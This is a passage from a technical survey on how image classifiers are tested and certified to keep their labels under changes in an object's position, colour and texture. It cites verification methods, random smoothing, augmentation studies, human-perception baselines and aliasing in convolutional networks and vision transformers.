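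Consistency is the direct measure of invariance, but it counts as successes the 140 images that kept a wrong label. Accuracy on both versions avoids this, but it mixes the effect of the shift with mistakes the classifier was already making. The tester can isolate the effect by looking only at the 800 images that were classified correctly before the shift. The classifier got 60 of these, or 7.5%, wrong after the shift. This figure is also fairer for comparing classifiers whose initial accuracy differs.

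Testers usually try more than one value of p. If a second shift made the classifier misclassify another 30 of the 740 images, it would be right on all three versions of 71% of the test images. That share cannot rise as the tester adds more shifts, so a finite set of tests gives an upper limit on how well the classifier meets the requirement over a whole range of shifts.

For continuous parameters, such as an angle, no list of tests can cover the whole range. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of a search that tries a million angles between 0° and 90°. A classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong in between. A proof that covers every angle in a range instead gives a lower limit on the smallest angle at which the classifier could fail.

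### Carrying bounds through a network

Invariance is easiest to prove when p can take only a limited number of values. A small picture has few possible whole-pixel shifts, so a computer can try them all. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for several small networks, taking about half a second per MNIST digit. They checked whether any shift could produce one randomly chosen wrong label. The average distance within which no shift did so was 4.1 to 5.5 pixels for MNIST, depending on the network, and 2.8 to 4.5 pixels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

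When p is continuous, the proof has to cover infinitely many images. If t has a formula, a verifier can do this by working with ranges of values. Suppose the edit adds an amount p between 0 and 0.1 to every pixel, and two pixels start at 0.5 and 0.2. After the edit, the first lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.3. If a neuron subtracts the second pixel from the first, its result must lie between 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The verifier repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a lower and an upper bound on each score. If the lower bound for "dog" is above the upper bound for every other label, the answer is "dog" for every p in the range.

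These ranges are wider than necessary because they don't capture the fact that both pixels rise by the same amount. p therefore cancels out, and the neuron's true result is always 0.3. The excess usually grows from layer to layer, and the final ranges for "dog" and "cat" may overlap even if the classifier never makes a mistake. If they overlap, the verifier's result is inconclusive.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep the link by bounding each pixel between two straight lines that depend on p. They illustrate the method with one pixel of a digit that rotates by an angle p between 0 and π/4 (45°):

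1. They compute the pixel's value at five angles. It is 0.98 at p = 0.1, for example, and 0.44 at p = 0.7.
2. They fit a line that stays as close as possible to these five values without going above any of them. The result is 1.07 − 0.90p.
3. The line might still be too high between the five angles. From a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change, they calculate that it is too high by at most 0.10.
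4. They lower the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90p, which is a valid lower bound for every angle in the range.

They find an upper line in the same way, do this for every pixel, and pass the lines to a standard verifier.

The main result for position concerns MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, including fractions of a pixel. The method proved that the label stays right for 77% of the digits that the network originally classified correctly, while simple ranges proved it for none. A random search found failures for 1%, which leaves 22% with neither a proof nor a known failure. Training made a large difference, as the proof succeeded on only 12% for a network trained in the ordinary way, and the random search found failures for 52%.

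Invariance to colour can be easier to verify than invariance to position, because hue has a simple formula. Mohapatra and colleagues wrote the formula as a few extra neurons and placed them in front of the network. The verifier then has to consider only the change in hue, instead of separate ranges for thousands of colour values. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they could guarantee the result for hue changes of up to 108° on average, out of 360° on the colour wheel, compared with only 0.4° using simple pixel ranges. As before, the guarantee was against one randomly chosen wrong label. A search for failures found the first ones at 118° on average, so the proof was close to the best possible.

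### Random smoothing

The networks in these proofs were small. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) obtained guarantees on ImageNet with random smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs. The method makes many copies of a picture, shifts each by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, classifies them, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, which is a new classifier built around the original network.

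Suppose "dog" is the answer for at least a share a of the random shifts, and every other label for at most a share b. If someone moves the picture by r pixels beforehand, the random shifts simply add to that move, so the bell curve keeps its shape and gets a new centre. When r is small, the old and new curves overlap so much that "dog" must remain the most common answer. The guarantee holds for

r < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

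where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the curve. With σ = 30 pixels, a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the label can't change for any move of less than about 70 pixels.

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate a and b exactly. Li and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 random shifts per picture, with a margin that leaves at most a 0.1% chance of error. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes methods of this kind as scalable but objects that they may still certify a range that contains failures.

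 For most purposes, a 0.1% risk per picture matters less than the cost, since every answer requires many runs of the network.

The smoothed classifier was guaranteed to give the right label for 50.0% of 500 ImageNet pictures under any shift of up to 100 pixels. It was still right on 69.2% after deliberate searches for shifts that would make it fail, so its true worst-case accuracy was probably between the two figures. For brightness changes of up to 40%, it was guaranteed to be right on 70.0%. An ordinary network was right on 74.4% of the unedited pictures, but on only 19.6% when tested against random brightness changes of up to 40%.

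All these proofs cover edits to the whole picture. Shifting the picture moves the dog and the grass together. Moving the dog alone would uncover grass that the photograph doesn't show, and no formula supplies those pixels. Recolouring the dog alone is easier, because a tester can outline the dog and apply the hue formula inside the outline.

### Certificates from 2026 and the problem of texture

Cohen and colleagues recently made exact proofs much faster by replacing the slow steps in Balunović and colleagues' method with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST digits that move by up to one pixel in each direction, the time per image fell from 461 seconds to 1.3 seconds. The proof succeeded for 98 of 100 digits, and the network classified 99 of the 100 correctly without any shift.

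Because it is faster, the verifier can also split a range into smaller pieces, which gives tighter bounds. For rotations of up to 30° either way, it certified 86% of the digits with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces. Larger images remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the method certified only 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°. The network used in that test had no special training for rotation.

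Texture seldom fits this approach because it has no comparable formula. Two numbers describe a shift and one describes a change of hue, but no short list of numbers describes the change from a smooth coat to a curly one, because each pixel's new value depends on the direction of the fur, the shape of the body and the light. A tester could write a formula that gradually blends a fixed pattern into the dog's outline, and a verifier could handle it. But the proof would cover only that pattern, and the pasted curls wouldn't follow the dog's body or its shadows. Generative models can produce more realistic changes without a formula.

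Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, work with the vectors that CLIP compares when it classifies a picture, rather than with pixels. A pair of phrases, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", defines a plane in the vector space. They rotate the part of the picture's vector that lies in this plane from one phrase towards the other, and leave the rest unchanged. Since the label depends only on comparisons between vectors, they can calculate exactly where it changes. In this example, the label stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the range and then became "samosa".

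The same method works for texture, colour and background, but the proof applies to vectors, and its link to real pictures is an assumption. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption on generated sequences of pet pictures whose texture gradually changed. They compared the share of the range over which the label stayed the same with the share they had calculated, and the two differed by 7.4 percentage points on average. For colour changes in a dataset of real textures, the difference was 21.3 points.

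It can also be unclear whether the edit preserves the right label. When the team looked for photographs close to the fully altered gyoza vector, they found one of a samosa. The rotation may have changed the kind of food as well as its shape, in which case "samosa" would be the right label.

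## Which changes of position, colour and texture should leave the label alone

Whether an edit preserves the right label depends on what the labels mean and what people will use them for. A repainted car is still a car, but recolouring a lemon green can make "lime" the right label. A tester therefore has to read the list of labels before deciding which edits should leave the label unchanged.

### Position in the frame and position in the scene

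Most everyday objects, such as dogs, keep the same label wherever they appear in the frame. In medical scans, though, left and right can matter. The heart normally sits mostly on the left side of the chest, but in a rare condition called dextrocardia it sits on the right, so mirroring a normal chest X-ray makes it look abnormal. Sliding the whole X-ray slightly across the frame doesn't change the correct label, because the heart keeps its place in the chest.

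In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor inside a vehicle. Under this definition, moving a person from the road to a lawn changes the correct label, even though the person looks the same. A change of position should therefore leave the label "pedestrian" alone only if the person stays on the road.

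Some labels describe little except position. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies that work on perception for automated driving. One interviewee described labelling each vehicle as being in the car's own lane or not, and said that annotators got confused when, for example, the car itself was changing lanes. Someone has to decide which lane a car is in while it crosses the line before anyone can say which shifts in position should leave such a label unchanged.

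### Colour and the list of labels

A car can have any paint, so repainting it should never change the label "car". For a classifier that sorts lemons from limes, however, turning a yellow fruit green may change the correct label.

Whether a change of colour should leave the label alone depends on the set of labels as well as the object. ImageNet has a single class called "traffic light", which is correct whether the lamp is red or green. But a self-driving car's classifier has to distinguish "stop" from "go", so changing the lamp from red to green in the same photograph changes the correct label.

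### Texture and material

A cat in a knitted coat is still a cat, but if an editing tool replaces the animal's whole surface with knitting, many people would say the picture shows a toy. A tester who wants to treat "knitted" as a texture that shouldn't change the label "cat" has to decide whether a toy cat counts as a cat.

Other classes, such as "velvet" and "wooden spoon" in ImageNet, depend on a material by definition. Changing a wooden spoon's surface to steel makes its label wrong, but a spatula with the same change is still a spatula.

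This causes trouble for Dunn and colleagues' constraint d on safe edits, which has to work for every image. A change from wood to steel is unsafe for some ImageNet pictures, so d would have to forbid it for all of them, including spatulas. The tester can avoid this by letting d depend on the right label as well:

if d(p, O(x)) is true, then O(t(x, p)) = O(x)

The tester may then apply the steel surface to a picture labelled "spatula" but not to one labelled "wooden spoon". But the tester must know each picture's label before choosing the edits, so unlabelled photographs are no longer enough. For ImageNet, somebody would also have to make up to 3,000 decisions, one for each of three features in each of 1,000 classes.

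### Features that help and features that define

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, tried to find out by experiment which features matter for which classes, using three networks that each received only one feature of the object. The shape network received the object's outline and estimated depth. The texture network received four grey patches cut from inside the object, and the colour network received a scrambled image with the original colours but no recognisable shapes.

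The team tested the networks on three groups of ImageNet classes. They expected shape to matter most in one group, texture in another and colour in the third. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Classes picked for | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| Texture | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| Colour | 70% | 73% | 82% |

The most useful feature also depended on which classes had to be told apart. Texture best distinguishes a zebra from a horse, but shape best distinguishes it from a car painted with zebra stripes. On a dataset of bird species, colour contributed most overall. People who classified the same reduced images also relied on different features for different classes.

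These results show which features predict a label, but not which features make it correct. If most fire engines in a collection are red, colour will help a network find them, but a white fire engine is still a fire engine. A tester can learn from an experiment like this that colour may matter for a class, but a person still has to decide whether changing the colour would change the correct label.

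### What happens when one rule covers every class

Developers already train classifiers to have the same invariances for every class through data augmentation, in which they randomly edit the training pictures but keep the labels. Random cropping takes part of a picture and enlarges it to full size. Colour jitter randomly alters brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Cropping does more than move an object, because it also changes the object's size and can remove it altogether.

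Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly severe cropping, from none to crops that could keep as little as 8% of the picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

Balestriero and colleagues explain part of the harm with a short proof. Suppose a crop of an academic gown shows only the wall behind it. The training label is still "academic gown", so a network that fits all its training labels must get that crop wrong. To estimate how often this might happen, they ran six trained networks on crops of different sizes. The networks still recognised some classes from 8% of the picture, but their accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. Colour jitter also affected some classes more than others.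 This evidence is indirect because it shows when networks stop recognising the object, and people may do better or worse.

False invariances can't explain all of the harm, because weight decay also lowered accuracy on some classes, and this training method keeps a network's adjustable numbers small without editing any pictures. The effect of cropping also depended on the network's design. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to help 4.5% of classes for ResNet-50, 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

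Faulty labels had also exaggerated the problem. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment and scored it with newer ImageNet labels that allow several right answers for a picture. For the 50 classes whose accuracy had fallen most, the average fall shrank from five percentage points to one. Under the new labels, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for barn spiders.

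Some of the harm remained, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that interactions between classes were one reason. A crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the training label "car". The network learns to classify wheels as "car", which lowers its accuracy on the separate class "wheel".

This also explains why accuracy on the harmed classes kept falling even when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the pictures of those classes. In the wheel example, the developer has to crop the pictures of cars less. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this by adjusting the cropping for the 50 classes that the classifier most often gave as new wrong answers. Accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while average accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.1 points, to 76.7%.

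Colour jitter had similar effects. It raised average accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered accuracy for a significant number of classes, and it often increased confusion between classes with distinct colours or textures. This is to be expected if colour matters for only a few classes.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to augmentation that mixes two training pictures into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a training method that narrowed the accuracy gap between classes in tests on five datasets.

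In the wheel example, which edits are safe for one class depends on the other classes in the list. Cropping a car down to its wheel is harmless if the only other label is "dog". A developer who adds a label therefore needs to recheck the edits that were safe for the old labels.

### Letting people set the limits

One proposal for deciding which changes should leave the label alone is to measure what people can still recognise. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. Hu and colleagues quantified this rule in an experiment with about 2,000 participants.

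They began with 50 image transformations from two software libraries. They kept those that they could apply at any strength and that could plausibly cause an accident, according to a checklist of computer vision hazards. After removing transformations that duplicated a hazard, they had eight: changes to the red, green and blue values (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel).

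Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then said whether it had shown a car. For each transformation, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. This gave 80,000 answers across all the transformations.

The strength setting of a transformation is a poor guide to how much a picture has changed for a viewer. Extra brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph, but easier to see in a dark one. Hu and colleagues therefore used a measure they call visual change. It builds on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered picture:

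visual change = 1 − VIF

A change scores 0 if it is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 if it leaves no information. One brightness change scored 0.507, while a heavy blur scored 0.985.

To find the limit for each transformation, the team sorted the altered pictures by visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They found a second limit for consistency, the point at which people began to give different answers for the altered picture and the original. These are the limits for ImageNet pictures:

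| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Colour jitter has the lowest limit for accuracy, probably because it alters the whole picture, including its brightness and contrast, so a car can blend into its surroundings. A car can be any colour, and this limit doesn't show how far a tester may change the colour of the car alone.

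The limits also depend on the source of the pictures. For CIFAR-10's small photographs, the accuracy limits were 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression. The limits were more stable within ImageNet. The team recalculated the curves behind them from random subsets of 60% of the pictures and found no significant difference.

### A worked check of ResNet-50

A classifier meets the accuracy requirement if it is at least as accurate on altered pictures within the human limit as it is on the originals. Hu and colleagues checked ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise with 200 random batches of 50 pictures:

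1. Its accuracy at telling cars from other things was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy pictures, a fall of 0.0045.
2. The standard deviation of this fall, estimated from the variation between batches, was 0.0061.
3. For 95% confidence, the fall plus 1.645 standard deviations must be no greater than zero.
4. The sum is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061, or about 0.0145, so ResNet-50 fails.

The margin makes this test very strict. With the same standard deviation, the margin is 1.645 × 0.0061, or about 0.010, so even a classifier whose accuracy didn't drop would fail. To pass, it would need to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, and ResNet-50 had less than half a point left to gain. All 13 classifiers in the study failed the requirements at this level of confidence. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that didn't cover the human range,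 but the strict margin must also have contributed.

The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative than the verdict. No classifier lost much more than half a percentage point on ImageNet pictures, but on CIFAR-10 a classifier trained for robustness lost eight points when the contrast changed.

None of the eight transformations moves an object or replaces its texture, and two of them alter colour, but only across the whole picture. Adding a shift in position to the list wouldn't be enough, because VIF applies only to changes that act like local fading plus added noise. For position, a tester could drop VIF and record how people's accuracy varies with the distance the object moves. Texture would be harder to test because it has no comparable scale.

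### Objections to the human standard

Drivers and radiologists look at things for longer than 200 milliseconds. The researchers chose a brief view to make the comparison with a network fairer, and the burst of noise limits further processing in the brain. With more time, people would probably tolerate larger changes. If so, the limits make the test too easy, and a classifier that passes could still do worse than an attentive person.

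The limits also come from a single question, whether the picture shows a car. They don't apply to identifying bird species, where people may need the colours that jitter alters. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that each new task, source of pictures and type of transformation needs new data. They argue that collecting it takes little time, since 5,000 glances of 0.2 seconds take 1,000 seconds, while labelling a typical training set takes about 600,000 seconds. The 1,000 seconds leave out the time people spend answering, and the time adds up over 1,000 classes.

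People also make mistakes. The method partly allows for this by comparing people's accuracy on altered pictures with their accuracy on the originals, so only additional errors lower the limit. But it can't detect label changes that people don't notice. An edit could turn the markings of one snake species into those of another, and most participants would give the same answer as before, even though the right label had changed. For narrow classes, the participants would have to be experts.

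Machines may be able to recognise things that people can't. The rule allows for this because it sets only a minimum, and developers can demand more. But if the best classifiers already recognise more than people do, the human limit is a weak requirement.

Several members of the team returned to this question in a larger experiment, reported in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), with 7,718 participants and 14 transformations. Participants chose among 16 categories, which partly answers the objection about the single question, but they still saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

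Shen and colleagues compared people and networks over the whole range of visual change, from 0 to 1, instead of using a cut-off. Their index is 1 minus the ratio of people's average lead over the network to people's average accuracy. If people average 80% accuracy and lead by 20 points on average, the index is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Stretches where the network is ahead don't raise the index, so it is 1 only if the network is never behind.

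None of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. For heavy Gaussian noise, three networks were more accurate than people once visual change passed about 0.85, which is below the human limit of 0.91 in the earlier study. All the networks date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

Retraining a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures improved its index for median blur from 0.64 to 0.83. The experiment also found that four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way as each other, and so did five kinds of blur. Testers may therefore be able to reuse the human data for one kind of noise on the other kinds, and likewise for blur, which would reduce the cost of collecting it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure excludes geometric changes such as moving an object.

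### Experts, law and standards

A domain expert can settle many cases without an experiment. Czarnecki and Salay recommend that the specification of a concept such as "pedestrian" list the features that may affect how well a system perceives it, including clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. Listing clothing amounts to requiring invariance to colour and texture, since a pedestrian in a red woollen coat is still a pedestrian.

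Sometimes the expert can start from a law. One requirement in *SeFaR*, from a set based on Virginia's driving code, is that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The condition includes the other vehicle's position but not its colour, its type or the background, so the expert lists those three as features that shouldn't matter. Position can't go on the list, because the rule no longer applies if the vehicle is moved into another lane. This approach works well when the rule includes everything relevant. A rule about stopping for school buses would make the type of vehicle matter.

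General laws and standards are less helpful. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention changes in an object's position, colour or texture.

Car engineers describe the conditions in which a system will operate, such as roads and weather, in an operational design domain. Habibullah and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, includes these descriptions. An operational design domain can specify that the car will drive in snow and darkness, but the developer still has to decide, for each class, whether the label should stay the same when an object's colour changes.

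## Changes of position

A dog can end up in a different part of the picture in three ways:

- In a wrap-around shift, which researchers call a cyclic shift, every pixel moves sideways and the columns that fall off one edge reappear at the other. The picture keeps all its pixels, which simplifies the mathematics, but no camera produces such a picture.
- In a camera shift, someone turns the camera slightly. A strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other.
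- In an object shift, the dog moves while the grass and trees stay where they are.

Wrap-around and camera shifts move a dog and the grass around it together, while an object shift changes what the dog is next to. A classifier could therefore be perfectly invariant to wrap-around shifts and still change its answer when the dog moves from the grass to a pond.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) distinguishes full invariance from partial invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it. A partially invariant classifier does so only for patterns that appeared in its training data or resemble them. Test images usually resemble training images, so a partially invariant classifier can look fully invariant in ordinary tests.

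### Why convolution doesn't guarantee invariance

Many people expected convolutional networks to be fully invariant to an object's position. In the 1980s, Kunihiko Fukushima designed a forerunner, the neocognitron, so that moving a pattern would leave the final response unchanged. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, so summing their output over all positions in a last step should give the same total wherever the pattern is.

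Apart from effects at the borders, this works if every layer keeps a value for every place. But most networks save computation by subsampling, or keeping only some of the values, such as every second one. The table shows what goes wrong when a row of eight numbers is subsampled by keeping places 1, 3, 5 and 7. In the last two rows, each number is averaged with its right-hand neighbour before subsampling.

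| | Row of numbers | Numbers kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Shifted by one | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Original, averaged first | 0 ½ ½ 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 ½ 0 0 | ½ |
| Shifted by one, averaged first | 0 0 ½ ½ 0 0 0 0 | 0 ½ 0 0 | ½ |

Without averaging, the 1 disappears when it moves by one place and comes back when it moves by two. Averaging keeps the result the same before and after the shift.

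Engineers call this kind of error aliasing. By the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal completely only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A single 1 among zeros contains very high frequencies, which averaging weakens.

The effect grows with each subsampling step. By its last layers, InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, keeps only one position in 60 in each direction. Only one shift in 3,600 (60 × 60) is therefore certain to leave its output unchanged.

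Averaging before subsampling removes the error, but a network's nonlinear steps, such as setting small values to zero, can bring it back. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which a single 1 is spread over its neighbours with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Keeping every second value then gives 0 4 4 0, or 1 6 1 0 if the 1 is moved by one place. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

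### Borders, patches and position codes

The borders of a picture also reveal location. Suppose a row of eight places contains a single 1 and the rest are 0s, and a filter outputs, at each place, the value of the right-hand neighbour. The 1 appears in the output unless it is at the first place, which has no place to its left. The largest output is therefore 0 if the 1 is at the left edge and 1 otherwise.

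Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can use effects at the image border to detect position. Their network had one convolutional layer, followed by a step that kept only the largest value across all positions. In theory this step discards location, but the network learned to tell where in the image a small patch was, without error. In deep networks the effect can reach far from the border, because each value in a late layer depends on a very large area of the image.

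Vision transformers have two further problems, which Michaeli and Soudry (2025) describe in *Alias-Free ViT*. If the network cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a sideways shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch, because each patch loses a column of pixels and gains one from its neighbour. A shift of exactly 16 pixels produces the same patches one place along. But most transformers add a position code to each patch, a list of numbers that depends on the patch's place in the grid, so the input to the next layer still changes.

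*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes a remedy for the instability caused by the patch grid that requires no retraining. The method runs the same model several times, starting the grid at a different pixel each time, and averages the results. This multiplies the computation needed for each answer and does not remove the position codes.

### One-pixel shifts

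Azulay and Weiss measured how often these effects change the label, using six trained networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In one test, they shrank each picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, put it at a random place on a black square of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel. The label changed for up to about 30% of the pictures, although a person can't see the difference.

A small picture on a black background may seem an unfair test because it looks unlike anything in ImageNet. In a second test, the researchers cut a random square out of each picture, as developers do in training, and moved the square by one pixel. This changed the label for 5% to 14% of the pictures, depending on the network.

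The gap between the two tests suggested that the networks were only partially invariant. To check, Azulay and Weiss measured how similar each picture was to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, and repeated the second test. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the pictures most similar to their neighbours, but it changed the label of the least similar ones nearly 30% of the time.

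Random cropping in training hadn't made classifiers invariant to position because it only teaches a network to give the same label to shifted copies of its training pictures, and those pictures are very alike. Nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Cropping them helps the network much less with a photo of a terrier taken from across a park.

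Azulay and Weiss examined three remedies:

- More augmentation: on CIFAR-10's small photographs, training on shrunken and shifted pictures helped mainly with pictures altered in the same way. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still reaches the same conclusion, that augmentation improves robustness to small shifts without enforcing invariance.
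- Blurring before subsampling: in networks that Richard Zhang had retrained this way, a one-pixel shift still changed the label for about 15% of the small pictures on black. The nonlinear steps are the likely reason.
- No subsampling at all: a network of this kind was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as one with subsampling (roughly 80%). But it needs far more computation, which made it impractical for larger pictures.

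### Camera shifts and large training sets

Since then, developers have trained models on far more pictures, hoping the variety would make them invariant. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this with camera shifts in *Lost in Translation*. They resized ImageNet pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 square, and moved the square by one pixel. They used 1,000 pictures in which the object stayed fully visible wherever the square was placed.

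The examples of using more data were OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. AFC, a convolutional network designed to be invariant to wrap-around shifts, was the example of changing the design.

The team compared labels before and after the shift. They also checked the vector that each model computes from a picture, because developers use these vectors for many other tasks. They found which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class had the most similar vector, and counted a change if the shift altered the match. The table gives the share of pictures affected by the most harmful one-pixel shift and by a random one.

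| Model | Match changes, worst shift | Label changes, worst shift | Label changes, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% | 2% |
| OpenCLIP | 43% | 15% | 6% |
| AFC | 10% | 3% | 1% |

The paper's summary gives the figures from the first column, about 40% for the leading models and 11% for AFC. That column is a strict test because two of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally good matches, and a tiny change in the vector can change which one matches best. The label columns are closer to the requirement on a classifier, and their results are much less alarming. But the risk grows with distance. When the square could move by up to nine pixels, the worst shift changed DINOv2's label for 16% of the pictures and OpenCLIP's for 35%.

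AFC's failures show that a guarantee for wrap-around shifts doesn't apply when new content enters at the edge, even if that content is only one column of pixels.

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that works with any trained classifier. A program scores every possible crop of a given size with a fixed formula, and the classifier receives only the crop with the highest score. The formula only has to select the same crop after the picture shifts, whether or not that crop contains the object. It can fail only if the best crop is near the edge of the picture or a better one has come into view.

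Suppose the picture is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide, and the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop. The chance that some shift of up to Δ pixels changes the label is then at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 1 − (83/87)², or about 9%. The method did better in practice, because a classifier often gives two different crops the same label. With DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the label for about 1% of the pictures, and accuracy fell from 84% to just under 83%.

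The guarantee weakens quickly as shifts get larger. For Δ = 9, the formula allows a 58% chance of a change. The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, and it doesn't apply to object shifts because they change the contents of the crops.

### Redesigning the network

Michaeli and Soudry modified XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, to remove the causes of its sensitivity to shifts in position. They filtered out high frequencies before each subsampling step and around the nonlinear steps, removed the positional encodings, and treated the image as wrapping around at its borders.

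Changes of position can also affect attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches. Ordinary attention compares every patch with every other, while XCiT's version compares channels, each of which holds one number per patch. It multiplies two channels patch by patch and adds up the products, so the sum stays the same if both channels shift together.

For the smallest version of the network, consistency under random wrap-around shifts rose from 83.7% to 99.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet went from 70.4% to 70.5%. For a larger version, consistency rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%.

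An older method, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which places to keep according to the picture's content. In the row of eight numbers, it would keep the even places when the 1 is in an even place. The method gave 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts, but only 87.5% for half-pixel shifts in the smallest network, compared with 98.7% for the alias-free design. The half-pixel figure is more useful because real cameras don't move in whole pixels.

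The alias-free network was also the most accurate in the comparison under the worst-case camera shift of up to six pixels, although its mathematical justification covers only wrap-around shifts. Its main drawback is slow training. The larger version took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original.

A change that needs far fewer resources can help older designs. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, ends with layers that have a separate weight for every place in the picture, so what they learn about a dog in the centre doesn't carry over to a dog at the side. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, added steps that average each filter's output over the whole picture. They tested the result on 160 ImageNet classes, shifting each picture by up to 50 pixels in each direction and wrapping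 it around to fill the gaps.

Shifting the images lowered the original network's accuracy by nine percentage points on average. The best variant lost five points and had about the same overall accuracy as the original. Another variant lost six points but reduced the number of trainable parameters from 5.2 million to 82,000.

Aliasing remained in a test on handwritten digits by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, whose networks kept one value from each block of two, three or four places. Accuracy rose and fell as the digit moved, and peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the block size. Averaging over the whole picture probably helps newer networks little, since ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 already did this when Azulay and Weiss found them sensitive to a shift of a single pixel.

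### When location is useful information

These remedies all rest on the assumption that a classifier should ignore position. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, asked when position helps. They trained vision transformers on several datasets, including EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by type of landscape, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs labelled with the middle digit.

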